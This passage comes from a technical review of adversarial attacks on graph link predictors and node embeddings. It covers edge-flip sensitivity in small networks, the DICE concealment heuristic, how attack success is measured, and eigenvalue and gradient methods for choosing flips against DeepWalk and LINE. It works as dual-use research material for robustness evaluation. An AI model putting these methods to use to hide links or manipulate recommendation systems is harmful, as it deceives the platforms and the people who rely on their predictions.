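Chen and colleagues attribute the first of these to the link's position. If members are grouped by the faction they joined when the club split, 11 friendships connect the two factions. The friendship between members 1 and 32 is the only one of these in which neither member has another friend in the opposite faction. Member 1 also has 16 friends, and their vectors tend to follow when member 1's vector moves away from the other faction.

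The tie at 1.75 is expected because swapping member 6 with 7 and member 5 with 11 leaves the club's network unchanged. Adding a link from 6 to 30 is therefore equivalent to adding one from 7 to 30. The matching scores suggest that retraining added little noise in this small network, although one tie is weak evidence.

### The most sensitive flips among the political books

Polbooks has 441 links and 5,460 pairs of books, and each book is labelled liberal, neutral or conservative. The sensitivities range from 0.033 to 16.91, a factor of about 500.

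| Rank | Books | Flip | Camps | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 and 102 | delete | neutral, liberal | 16.91 |
| 2 | 3 and 98 | add | conservative, liberal | 15.53 |
| 3 | 3 and 87 | add | conservative, liberal | 15.42 |
| 4 | 28 and 33 | add | neutral, conservative | 14.98 |
| 15 | 7 and 58 | delete | neutral, conservative | 14.64 |
| 5,458 | 37 and 39 | add | both conservative | 0.035 |
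| 5,459 | 8 and 12 | delete | both conservative | 0.034 |
| 5,460 | 72 and 75 | delete | both liberal | 0.033 |

Even the highest score is modest when spread over the whole network. Averaged over 5,460 pairs, 16.91 comes to about 0.003 per pair, equivalent to every probability moving from 0.50 to 0.54. The change is probably more concentrated than that. If it all fell on the 207 pairs that include book 46 or book 102, the average would be 0.08, equivalent to a move from 0.50 to 0.69. The truth should lie between these two cases, since the other books move too, but less.

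Raw scores from different networks are hard to compare. For example, deleting the friendship between members 1 and 32 of the karate club scores only 2.52, but that is 0.0045 per pair, which is higher than the per-pair score of the worst flip in Polbooks.

In the political books network, no single flip scores far above the rest. The top 15 score between 14.64 and 16.91, and 13 of them are additions. Deletions are still overrepresented, making up 13% of the top 15 but only 8% of all possible flips.

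### Why these flips matter most

The force and stiffness from the previous section explain most of this pattern. Members of opposite camps tend to be far apart, so a new link between them pulls hard. If two nodes are already close, the force is small whether or not they are linked. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that when a link is added inside a camp, the number of links a node has makes little difference.

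How far a flip moves a node depends on the node's other links. Each of the five most sensitive additions includes at least one of books 33, 87, 91 and 98, which sit far from the opposing camp and have no links to it. Chen and colleagues add that such flips tend to involve nodes with few links. Little holds these nodes in their old positions, and one new neighbour is a large share of all their neighbours. The flips are also hard to notice because the nodes are obscure.

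Deleting a book's only link to another camp works in the opposite way. The link between books 46 and 102 was the only one either book had to another camp. Without it, nothing pulls either book directly towards the other side, and the predicted probabilities of many links between the camps fall together. Chen and colleagues explain the deletion between books 7 and 58 differently. Those books lie near the boundary between liberal and conservative books, where many predictions are close to undecided and so change easily.

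Links between popular books in the same camp rank lowest. Books 72 and 75 have 22 and 16 links, and books 8 and 12 have 25 each. When a book has that many links to books close to it in the embedding, removing one changes hardly anything.

### The DICE heuristic

These findings agree with only half of a well-known rule for altering networks, called DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"). Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* for groups that want to avoid being found by community-detection software. Given a budget of b changes, the group deletes d links among its own members and uses the remaining b − d to link members to outsiders.

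They based the rule on modularity, a score that is high when a division of the network has many links within groups and few between them. Many detection programs look for the division with the highest modularity. Deleting the group's internal links and adding external ones both make it look less like a group. The rule is easy to carry out, since on Facebook it means unfriending some members and sending requests to classmates, neighbours or strangers.

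Other researchers later used DICE as a baseline for attacks on link predictors. *GraphAttacker* (2021) describes one adaptation, in which the attacker deletes some links of the target pair's two nodes at random and connects those nodes to nodes of other categories. DICE is still used for its original purpose. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls it widely used and gives it a parameter for the share of the budget spent on deletions.

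The case studies support "connect externally" but count against "disconnect internally", because the two least sensitive of all 5,460 flips in Polbooks are deletions inside a camp. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attack on link prediction should also delete external links, and that DICE may be unsuitable for such attacks.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, some deletions inside a faction do matter. The link between members 1 and 12 is an example, because member 12 has no other link. A deletion seems to be harmless when other links play the same role, which is common inside a dense group but not guaranteed. Second, sensitivity adds up changes over the whole network, while an attacker who wants to hide one particular link cares only about that link's probability. Deleting a nearby link could lower that probability while barely changing the total.

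Whether internal deletions work also depends on the task. Heo and colleagues estimated the influence of single edges in graph neural networks that classify nodes, on six datasets. On average, deleting a link between two nodes with the same label did more harm than deleting one between nodes with different labels, which fits the DICE rule of thumb. But on the PubMed citation network, changing 5% of the edges by DICE lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 73.5%, while choosing the same number by their estimated influence on the model's validation loss lowered it to 69.9%.

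### How far the pattern extends

Chen and colleagues studied the pattern in two networks of 34 and 105 nodes, with one embedding method. They tested the approximations with vectors of eight numbers but described the most and least sensitive flips only for vectors of two. Two dimensions leave so little room that members 6 and 7 of the karate club land on the same spot, which Chen and colleagues say higher dimensions would avoid. The published results don't show whether a bridge between camps would matter more or less in higher dimensions.

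They also report one sensitivity per flip and mention no repeated training runs. Embedding methods often give different results when trained twice on the same graph. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained more than 150,000 embeddings with five methods and found that the differences between runs can depend heavily on the number of dimensions. For node2vec, the differences generally shrank as the dimensions increased. The study did not include CNE or embeddings with fewer than four dimensions. Still, 15 flips in Polbooks have scores between 14.64 and 16.91, so a second run could well reorder them. It is very unlikely to swap the top of the list with the bottom, where the scores are hundreds of times smaller.

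In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) tested 14 kinds of attack on nine embedding methods, including DeepWalk, node2vec and LINE but not CNE. They changed many edges at once, usually 20% of the total, and chose them by simple rules instead of scoring each flip.

In one task close to link prediction, they trained an embedding on the attacked network and measured how well it could recover the original network's links. Deleting the links between the most popular nodes did the most damage, whereas in Polbooks single deletions between popular books were the least sensitive flips. Both results can hold because a popular node that loses one of its 25 links still has 24 others to hold it in place, which is no longer true once most of them are removed. Scores for single flips therefore can't be added up to predict the effect of a large attack.

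In the same study, Mara and colleagues also found that DICE can backfire. They applied it to a university database in which students, courses and other items are nodes and no link joins two nodes of the same type. DICE had no internal links to delete, and the links it added followed the network's existing pattern. A classifier trained on node2vec's vectors then made fewer mistakes as the attack grew stronger.

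## How is attack success measured, and what does each measure miss?

An attacker who wants to hide one friendship needs a narrower measure than the sensitivity score. Papers on such attacks use at least five measures of success, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same attack. The reported figure also depends on the attacker's budget, the baseline, the number of targets, and how much the predictions would have changed without an attack.

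### Five measures

The most direct measure is the change in the target pair's score, but this does not show whether a yes-or-no prediction flipped. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 can reverse the prediction, while a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 may not. The measure is also little use for comparing predictors that score pairs in different ways, because a change of 0.2 in a probability means something different from a change of 0.2 in a cosine similarity.

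*Link Prediction Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2018; not the Chen of the CNE study) defines the attack success rate as the share of targets for which the attack makes the predictor wrong within the budget. The predictor predicts a link when the score is above 0.5, so a link whose score falls to 0.49 counts the same as one whose score falls to 0.01.

The same paper reports the average number of links an attack had to modify, counting a failed attack as having used its full budget.

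Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, also report the prediction margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the wrong one. A true link with a predicted probability of 0.8 has a margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong. Unlike the success rate, the margin shows how close a failed attack came to changing the prediction.

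AUC and average precision measure how well the scores rank a whole set of pairs. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen non-link, counting ties as half (*SSNE*, 2020). Average precision is calculated by ranking the pairs from highest to lowest score, finding the share of true links among the pairs up to and including each true link, and averaging those shares.

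Suppose an attack lowers the scores of two links and two non-links by 0.2 each:

| Pair | Score before | Score after | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second link | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| First non-link | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second non-link | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

AUC and average precision are 1 before and after the attack, because both links still score higher than both non-links. The average margin stays at 0.35 because the gains on the non-links cancel the losses on the links. But the second link has fallen below 0.5, so the success rate is 25%, or 50% if the attacker only wanted to hide links.

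If a different attack lowers only the second link's score, from 0.6 to 0.35, the success rate is again 25%. But the link now ranks below a non-link, so AUC falls to 0.75 and average precision to 0.83. Which measure matters depends on how people use the predictor. The order of the scores matters for a site that shows each user ten suggestions, while a program that flags every pair above a cut-off depends on the scores themselves.

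A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense for Lin and colleagues' model, which they trained on equal numbers of links and non-links. It fails for CNE, whose probabilities in the karate club can't exceed 24% with the plain prior and the settings used earlier. CNE would predict no links at all, so an attacker would have no predicted link to hide and could never create one. The operator could instead count the 78 highest-scoring pairs as links, but then a flip could reverse a pair's prediction just by moving other pairs past it in the ranking.

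### Why a high AUC can mislead

*Synthetic graphs for link prediction benchmarking* (2024) gives a common reason for choosing AUC, that it needs no threshold. Like many studies, the paper uses a test set with as many non-links as links. Sinha et al. (2018), in *Systematic Biases in Link Prediction*, call such a sample "highly unrealistic" because large real networks have far more non-links. The ratio of non-links to links affects average precision but not AUC.

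The Facebook graph that Grover and Leskovec used, with 4,039 users and 88,234 links, shows how much average precision depends on the number of non-links tested. Suppose half the links are hidden and a predictor ranks 1% of the non-links above all the hidden links and the other 99% below them. Its AUC is 0.99. In a test set with equal numbers of hidden links and non-links, that 1% is about 440 pairs, and the average precision is 0.95. Over the whole network, it is about 81,000 pairs, so the predictor's first 81,000 suggestions would all be wrong, and the average precision is 0.20.

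An attack that pushed every hidden link from the top of the list to just behind those 81,000 pairs would lower the AUC only from 1 to 0.99.

Menand and Seshadhri (2024) argue in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings* that AUC gives a biased picture of link prediction because true links are so rare. Their measure, VCMPR@k, judges the top k predictions for each node separately, and predictors with very high AUC scores did poorly on it.

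*Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks* (2024) found that AUC was the second-best measure for telling link prediction algorithms apart, behind a refinement of it called the H-measure. This held across different kinds of networks and algorithms. The result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a measure can rank predictors reliably and still overstate how good they all are. AUC is therefore reasonable for comparing two attacks that aim to damage a predictor's overall ranking, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person will still see a particular suggestion.

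### How an attack can produce an AUC of 0

Lin and colleagues attacked SEAL, a graph neural network that uses the small part of the graph around two nodes to predict whether they are linked. On NS, a network of co-authorships among network scientists, the attack lowered SEAL's AUC from 0.959 to 0.000. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the attack seems to have made SEAL's predictions far worse than chance.

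However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The first covers the 548 pairs in the test set. The second covers 20 pairs per run, half of them links, which Lin and colleagues drew at random from the pairs that SEAL already predicted correctly. Every link in such a set starts with a predicted probability above 0.5 and every non-link with one below it, so the AUC before the attack is exactly 1. The attack reversed all 20 predictions, which put every link below every non-link, so the AUC had to be 0 and adds no information beyond the 100% success rate.

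The attacker also chose separate flips for each target, so the 20 scores come from 20 different altered graphs, and no operator would see them in one ranking. If a single graph did give an AUC of 0, the operator could reverse the ranking and have a perfect predictor.

It is reasonable to calculate a success rate only over predictions that were correct before the attack, since an attacker can't reverse a prediction that is already wrong. The rate also depends on which correct predictions are targeted. Lin and colleagues tested the 10 targets with the largest margins separately from the 10 with the smallest, and the large-margin targets were harder to attack.

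### Budgets

Studies allow attackers very different numbers of flips:

- One flip, as in the sensitivity scores
- A fixed count, such as three flips for every target
- The target pair's total degree, which is the number of links its two nodes have between them
- A share of all the links in the graph

A fixed number of flips is a larger change for a node with few links than for one with many. With three flips, Chen, Shi and colleagues reversed 68% of the NS targets with a total degree of 2 or 3, but fewer than 10% of those with a total degree above 30.

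A budget equal to the pair's total degree allows more flips for pairs whose predicted link probability is harder to change. In the karate club, it allows 4 flips for members 15 and 16 and 33 for members 1 and 34. Those 33 flips equal 42% of the club's friendships and would be enough to leave both members with no friends. Chen, Shi and colleagues used this budget, leaving out the target link itself, and so did Lin and colleagues. On the Facebook graph, the budget averages about 190 flips, which is only 0.2% of the network's links but would be enough to remove all the two people's other links.

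*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) allowed the attacker to flip between 1% and 5% of all links. On Cora, 1% is about 54 flips for a single target pair, although the average paper has only four links. On the karate club network, 1% would be less than one flip.

Success rates under different budgets can't show which attack is stronger. Li and colleagues hid 45% of their targets on Cora with about 54 flips per target. Chen, Shi and colleagues reversed 56% of theirs on NS with about 10 flips per target, but against a different model. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same model and targets, then plotting success rate against the number of flips.

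The success rate also depends on which links the attacker can change. On USAir, the success rate of Lin and colleagues' attack fell from 96% to 66% when each flip had to involve a node from a random quarter of the network.

The average number of modified links still depends on the budget, because a failed target counts as using all of it. Suppose attack A reverses half its targets with 2 flips each and fails on the rest, while attack B reverses every target with 6 flips. With a budget of 10, both average 6. With a budget of 20, A's average rises to 11 if it still fails on the same targets, whereas B's stays at 6.

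On a network of yeast proteins, random flips never succeeded against two of the predictors that Chen, Shi and colleagues tested, so the average number of flips in those attacks is the average budget. It was 71 flips for a graph neural network and 142 for the common-neighbours score. The doubled budget explains at least part of why the team's own method succeeded on 100% of targets against common neighbours but only 70% against the neural network.

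### Baselines

A baseline shows how much of an attack's success comes from choosing flips well. The simplest one flips edges at random, but it can be far too weak. Chen, Shi and colleagues made half of their random flips deletions and half additions, anywhere in the network. On NS, with about 10 flips, these touch either node of the target pair in only about 4% of attempts, so almost any method that targets the pair will beat this baseline. Random flips among the edges that touch the target pair would be a harder test.

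Degree and PageRank baselines pick edges between important nodes. Degree is a node's number of links, and PageRank scores a node by how often somebody following links at random would land on it. These baselines test whether a method that needs more computation does better than a quick guess about where the network is vulnerable. They can be strong, as Mara and colleagues found when they deleted the links between the most popular nodes. Chen, Shi and colleagues compared their method with random flips, DICE and a simpler gradient attack, but not with a degree or PageRank baseline.

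Li and colleagues used random rewiring, which they call a null model. It removes links at random and reconnects them elsewhere, so the total number of links stays the same. On Cora, 2 of 20 target links were hidden with a budget of 1%, and the same number with a budget of 5%. If the rewiring had caused this, the larger budget would probably have hidden more links. With so few targets this is weak evidence, but something else, such as retraining, may have been responsible.

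### How much 20 targets can show

Li and colleagues made 20 attempts for each setting, so every success rate in their tables is a multiple of 5%. Their 45% on Cora is 9 successes out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. The two best rival attacks each succeeded 7 times out of 20, or 35%. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur about 75% of the time if the attacks were equally good.

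Using the same 20 targets for every attack would make the comparison more sensitive, but a net difference of two targets would still give a p-value of at least 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 45% and 35% would require about 375 targets per attack.

Other comparisons in the study are better supported. The gap between 45% and the 10% for random rewiring has a p-value of about 0.03. The study's attack ranked first or tied for first at hiding links in all nine combinations of network and budget. This is better evidence than any single gap, though results on the same network may share targets. The attack's 100% success rate for creating false links on Cora was 20 out of 20, which is still consistent with a true rate as low as 84%.

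Creating links was much easier than hiding them, so a single success rate for both would depend mostly on the mix of targets. With equal numbers of each, it would be about 72%, which doesn't match the rate for either task.

AUC is also less reliable with small samples. *SSNE* compares 672,400 random pairings of a link and a non-link to keep the error below 0.001 with 90% confidence. A set of 10 links and 10 non-links allows only 100 pairings, all of which reuse the same 20 scores.

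### The missing noise floor

A poisoning attack works through retraining, which often changes the predictions even on the same graph, because training involves random choices such as the starting vectors and the random walks. The change from these choices alone is a noise floor, and the effect of a flip needs to stand out above it. (An evasion attack doesn't have this problem, provided the model gives the same output each time it sees the same graph.)

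Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, trained five methods 30 times each on unchanged graphs. HOPE, which factorizes a matrix of similarities between nodes, gave almost the same vectors every time. GraphSAGE, a graph neural network that samples neighbours at random, gave very different ones. For LINE, node2vec and SDNE, 20% to 80% of a node's nearest neighbours matched between two runs, depending heavily on the dataset.

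Link predictors may be steadier than that suggests, because they depend on how two vectors relate to each other. For LINE, node2vec and SDNE, the angle between two nodes' vectors mostly varied by about two degrees or less between training runs. For two vectors 60 degrees apart, a two-degree change moves the cosine similarity by about 0.03. If a flip moves the score by that much, a single retraining isn't enough to tell whether the flip or chance caused it.

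This is hard to see from overall accuracy. In the same study, the accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings hardly varied between runs, but the predictions for individual nodes often did. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat runs with different random seeds as interchangeable because their overall scores are similar. That is risky in a study of targeted attacks, which focuses on individual predictions.

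The 2026 study of dimensions by Schumacher and colleagues included two link-prediction datasets, one of drug interactions and one of co-authorships. Across its datasets, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence) between the predictions of two runs was commonly between 0.0001 and 0.01. If every prediction were near 50% and moved equally, this range would correspond to shifts of roughly 1 to 14 percentage points. Schumacher and colleagues point out that even small differences can reverse predictions close to the cut-off.

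For comparison, the most sensitive flip in the political books network had the same average effect as moving every probability from 50% to 54%. That is within the range of the retraining noise, although the noise figures come from other methods and larger networks, and nobody has published a figure for CNE on this network. The flip should be easier to detect in pairs near the flipped edge than in a total over all pairs.

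Fixing only some sources of randomness may not make predictions much more stable. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) studied embeddings of knowledge graphs, whose links are labelled facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting values, the order of the training facts, the sampling of false facts, the random switching-off of parts of the network, and the hardware. Each source alone made the predictions about as unstable as the others. Letting several trained models vote reduced the instability only a little. An attacker doesn't control the operator's random seed, so an attack that works with only one seed is unreliable.

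A better test would train the model many times on both the original and the altered graph, then compare the target pair's two sets of scores. If the pair's probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, detecting a shift of 0.03 with 80% probability takes about 17 runs on each graph, and detecting a shift of 0.06 takes about six. For success rates, the equivalent test would retrain on the unchanged graph and count how many targets' predictions reverse without an attack. Li and colleagues' tables don't report this, so the 2 reversals out of 20 they found under random rewiring are the closest available estimate of how many reversals happen by chance.

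### When confidence changes but the answer doesn't

Some attacks deliberately avoid reversing predictions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked the calibration of graph neural networks that sort nodes into classes in *The Confidence Trap*. Their attack flips links of the target node to push the predicted probabilities towards an even split between the classes, and it corrects course if the predicted class changes.

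One study measured the damage by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On PubMed, a model already calibrated by a standard method had an error of 0.055. A simple version of the attack raised it to 0.074, and the full version to 0.135. A success rate that counts reversed predictions would be zero for both versions.

Success rates can fail to distinguish between attacks even when researchers redefine success. Dang and colleagues counted how many of 100 attacks lowered the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. Random flips of the target's own links scored 100 out of 100, the same as the full attack, but they lowered confidence by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the full attack. The result also shows that random flips can be a strong baseline when they stay close to the target.

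Dang and colleagues did not test link prediction, but the same thing could happen there. If a link predictor is right 90% of the time and an attack lowers its confidence in every answer to just over 50%, the calibration error would be about 0.4 even though no prediction is reversed. In the example with four pairs, the links could fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.52 and 0.51, while the non-links rose from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.49 and 0.48. The success rate would be zero and the AUC would still be 1, but an investigator who follows up only pairs with a probability above 0.75 would no longer follow up the first link.

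## How are flips chosen when the embedding comes from random walks?

DeepWalk and node2vec learn their vectors from sampled random walks. An attacker can't differentiate through the sampling, although CNE's formula for a link probability can be differentiated. A walk that reaches member 20 of the karate club next goes either to member 34 or somewhere else, and there is no walk in between.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) and Sun et al. (2018) both got around this by replacing the walks with a fixed matrix that DeepWalk approximately factorizes. They used the matrix to choose flips in different ways and reached opposite conclusions about whether adding or deleting links does more harm.

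### The matrix behind DeepWalk

DeepWalk pairs each node in a random walk with the nodes up to T steps before or after it, where T is called the window. A common version of the training, negative sampling, also draws b random nodes for each real pair and trains the model to tell the real neighbour from the random ones.

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that as the walks get longer, this amounts to factorizing a matrix whose entry for nodes i and j is

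ln [ (1/T) Σᵣ (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ ÷ (dⱼ / vol) ] − ln b, with r running from 1 to T

P holds the probabilities of a single step, in which the walk follows a random link from the current node. (Pʳ)ᵢⱼ is therefore the probability that a walk from i is at j after r steps. The number of links at j is dⱼ, and vol is the sum of these numbers over all nodes, so a long walk spends a fraction dⱼ/vol of its time at j. The ratio inside the logarithm measures how much more often j appears near i than it would by chance.

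In the karate club, a walk from member 1 has no chance of being at member 34 after one step and a 5.6% chance after two, through one of their four shared friends. With a window of two, the average is 2.8%. A long walk spends 10.9% of its time at member 34, so the ratio of the average to this share is 0.26. Deleting the friendship between members 20 and 34 removes one of the four routes and lowers the ratio to 0.17.

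Factorizing the matrix means finding two low-dimensional vectors for each node, xᵢ and yᵢ, such that the dot product of xᵢ and yⱼ is close to the entry for i and j. The x vectors are the embedding. The second-order part of LINE does the same factorization with a window of one, so its matrix has a finite entry only where two nodes share a link.

The proof of equivalence assumes that the graph is connected, undirected and not bipartite. A graph of shoppers and products is bipartite if every link joins a shopper to a product. The result is for negative sampling, but the original DeepWalk used a different shortcut called hierarchical softmax. The step from training to matrix, which Qiu and colleagues took from earlier work on word vectors, also assumes that the vectors are long enough to fit each matrix entry separately. An attacker can still use the matrix as a guide, provided the final test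 is run after retraining the real method on the altered graph, as both groups did.

### Scoring a flip by its eigenvalues

Any matrix is a sum of patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The best embedding with K numbers per node keeps the K strongest patterns and drops the rest. Bojchevski and Günnemann measure the quality of an embedding by how much it has to drop:

loss = √(σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …)

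Here σₖ₊₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern the embedding leaves out. An attacker who can estimate the singular values for an altered graph knows roughly how badly DeepWalk will represent it, without sampling random walks or training embeddings.

Recomputing the singular values for every possible flip would take too long, so they look for a quantity that is easier to update. They solve Au = λDu once, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix holding each node's number of links. Each solution gives every node i a value uᵢ, and the average value of a node's neighbors is λ times its own. λ is always between −1 and 1. When λ is close to 1, neighbors have similar values, for example when u is positive in one community and negative in another.

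Flipping the edge between i and j changes each λ by approximately

Δλ ≈ δ [ 2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²) ]

where δ is +1 for an added link and −1 for a deleted one, and the values are scaled so that the sum of dᵢuᵢ² is 1. The term 2uᵢuⱼ comes from the new entry in A. The term with λ comes from D, because the flip also changes how many links i and j have.

If a pattern has λ = 0.9 and two nodes both have the value 0.1 in it, linking them raises λ by 0.002. If their values are 0.1 and −0.1, putting them on opposite sides of the pattern, linking them lowers λ by 0.038, a change 19 times as large. A link between communities therefore disturbs the pattern that separates them far more than a link within a community does.

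To turn the new λ's into a loss, Bojchevski and Günnemann add up the first T powers of each one, where T is the number of steps in the window, and divide by the smallest number of links any node has. The results are upper bounds on the singular values of the matrix before the logarithm. The loss is the sum of the squares of all but the K largest. They leave out the logarithm because there was no known way to calculate its effect on the singular values. The calculation takes a few seconds on their networks. The attacker scores each flip separately and makes the highest-scoring ones, up to the budget. Recomputing the exact eigenvalues as flips were made did not improve the results.

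### A check on three nodes

The formula is easy to test by hand on a path of three nodes, 1–2–3. Adding a link between nodes 1 and 3 turns the path into a triangle.

| Values at nodes 1, 2, 3 | λ in the path | Estimated λ in the triangle | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The estimate is right for the pattern in which every node has the same value, which no flip can change. For the other two patterns, the estimated change in λ has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be.

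The reason is the same as for the gradient in CNE. If the new link had a strength t between 0 and 1, the true λ for the second pattern would be −t/(1 + t), while the formula gives −t. At a strength of 0.1 these are −0.09 and −0.10, and the gap grows as the link approaches full strength. The error is large here because the new link doubles the number of links at both of its ends. If nodes 1 and 3 shared ten friends instead of one, the true value would be −0.09 and the estimate −0.10.

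Real networks are much closer to that second case. For 5,000 random flips in Cora, Bojchevski and Günnemann found errors several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

The more important test compares the final score with the true loss, with the logarithm put back. Over 20,000 random flips in Cora, with 32 numbers per node, the correlation was 0.90. They also tried the more obvious method of differentiating the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix, and its correlation was only 0.11. They attribute this to the size of a flip, the same problem that the gradient had in CNE. Their closed form also uses a first-order estimate, but only for the eigenvalues. It then computes the powers, squares and sorting from the estimated eigenvalues instead of approximating those steps linearly, which probably explains much of the difference.

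A high correlation with the loss does not guarantee harm to a link predictor. Among the simple baselines, deleting links between nodes with many links raised the loss most but was not the most damaging to node classification, which Bojchevski and Günnemann used as a stand-in for general quality.

### Aiming at particular links

An attacker who cares about certain links needs to know where individual vectors will go, and eigenvalues don't show that. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore estimate the change in the patterns too:

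Δu ≈ −(A − λD)⁺ (ΔA − Δλ D − λ ΔD) u

ΔA and ΔD are the changes that the flip makes to A and D, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. Much like the force and stiffness in CNE, the bracket gives the disturbance, most of it at the two ends of the flipped edge, and the pseudo-inverse spreads it over the rest of the graph. Because the pseudo-inverse does not depend on the flip, the attacker computes it once for each pattern and reuses it for every candidate. This took a few minutes on the networks tested.

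The attacker picks a set of target pairs, some linked and some not, and trains an embedding on the graph without the target links. For each candidate flip, the attacker estimates the new vectors, scores every target pair by the product of its two vectors, and computes the average precision over the set. The attacker then chooses the flips that give the lowest average precision, but may not flip the target pairs themselves.

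The targets in the experiment were a random 10% of the links and three times as many non-links. On Cora, flipping about 12.5% of the links lowered the retrained DeepWalk's performance by almost 10%, more than any baseline did. The version of Cora used has 7,981 links (the paper's count of 15,962 appears to include each link twice), so this is about 1,000 flips against some 3,200 target pairs. With about one flip for every three targets, the attacker has to find flips that worsen the predictions for many pairs at once, so the result is a poor guide to how hard it is to change a single prediction.

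Bojchevski and Günnemann also tested their general attack with a restricted attacker. They put a random 10%, 25% or 50% of Cora's nodes off limits and discarded every candidate flip that touched one. The attack damaged node classification less as the restriction grew, but even at 50%, where only about a quarter of all pairs remain available, it did more harm than the baselines. This is encouraging for an attacker who controls many accounts, but the experiment doesn't test much tighter restrictions, such as controlling only ten accounts in a large network.

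### Do the chosen edges have anything in common?

Bojchevski and Günnemann looked at the top 1,000 edges that their attack selected on Cora. The edges joined nodes with few, moderate and many links, and their centrality, a measure of how important an edge's position is, had much the same distribution as that of all the other edges. Looking only for popular nodes or busy routes through the network would therefore miss many of the edges that the attack finds using eigenvalues.

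Gupta and Chakraborty (2021), in *VIKING*, also found that neither the number of links nor the centrality distinguished the chosen edges on Cora and Citeseer, another citation network. Their attack is very different because it ignores the embedding. It scores a flip by how much the flip lowers the share of each node's neighbours that belong to the node's own community. This requires community labels, but labels for 10% of the nodes were enough for the attack to work.

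*Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval* proves that no formula based on the two nodes' numbers of links can exactly predict how far deleting an edge will push a target down a ranking, because the effect depends on links several steps away. Such a formula could still give a useful estimate. In the manuscript's experiments on graph neural networks, deleting a target's links according to its neighbours' numbers of links demoted 38% of targets on Cora, compared with 29% for VIKING and 60% for the manuscript's trained estimator. Simple rules therefore find some harmful edges but miss many others.

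These studies asked about degree and centrality and did not check whether the edges crossed between communities. Sun and colleagues did look at that.

### Gradient descent on a blurred graph

Sun and colleagues start from the same matrix but let every entry of the adjacency matrix take any value from 0 to 1, so a link can be partly present. The score of a target pair then depends smoothly on every entry, and the attacker can trace the derivative from the score to the vectors, from the vectors to the DeepWalk matrix, and from that matrix to the graph.

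The middle stage has a short formula. If the context vectors y stay fixed, the best vector for node i responds to a change in entry Zᵢⱼ of the matrix at the rate

∂xᵢ/∂Zᵢⱼ = (Σⱼ′ yⱼ′ yⱼ′ᵀ)⁻¹ yⱼ

The sum runs over the nodes that have an entry in row i. As before, this is a force divided by a stiffness, and the stiffness is built from the context vectors.

The attacker moves all the entries a small step in the direction that helps the attack, clips them to between 0 and 1, and repeats. Absent links start at 0.001 because an entry of exactly zero has no gradient. The attacker then rounds, adding the absent links whose values are closest to 1 or deleting the existing links whose values are closest to 0. Sun and colleagues round only once, at the end. They note that rounding every few steps would lose less accuracy but can take longer to converge.

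Their derivative treats each node's number of links as constant. This is a significant simplification on a sparse graph, where one more link can raise a node's total by half. Bojchevski and Günnemann's formula includes this effect in its λ term. However, descent changes all the entries together, so one change can depend on others, whereas the eigenvalue method scores each flip as if it were the only one.

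Sun and colleagues first attacked whole test sets, made up of hidden links and an equal number of non-links. The attacker knew which pairs were in the test set but could not flip them. The table gives the average precision after retraining.

| Network and method | No attack | 25 chosen additions | 300 chosen additions | 300 random additions | 300 chosen deletions | 300 random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
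| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.503 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.913 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.886 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.810 | 0.433 | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.918 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.936 | 0.880 | 0.893 |

A random order scores about 0.5 when there are equal numbers of links and non-links. Adding 300 well-chosen links lowered DeepWalk's score to about that level on Cora and below it on Citeseer, where 300 links are about 8% of the network's 3,668. Adding random links had no effect. For DeepWalk on Cora, adding 25 chosen links did as much harm as deleting 300 chosen links.

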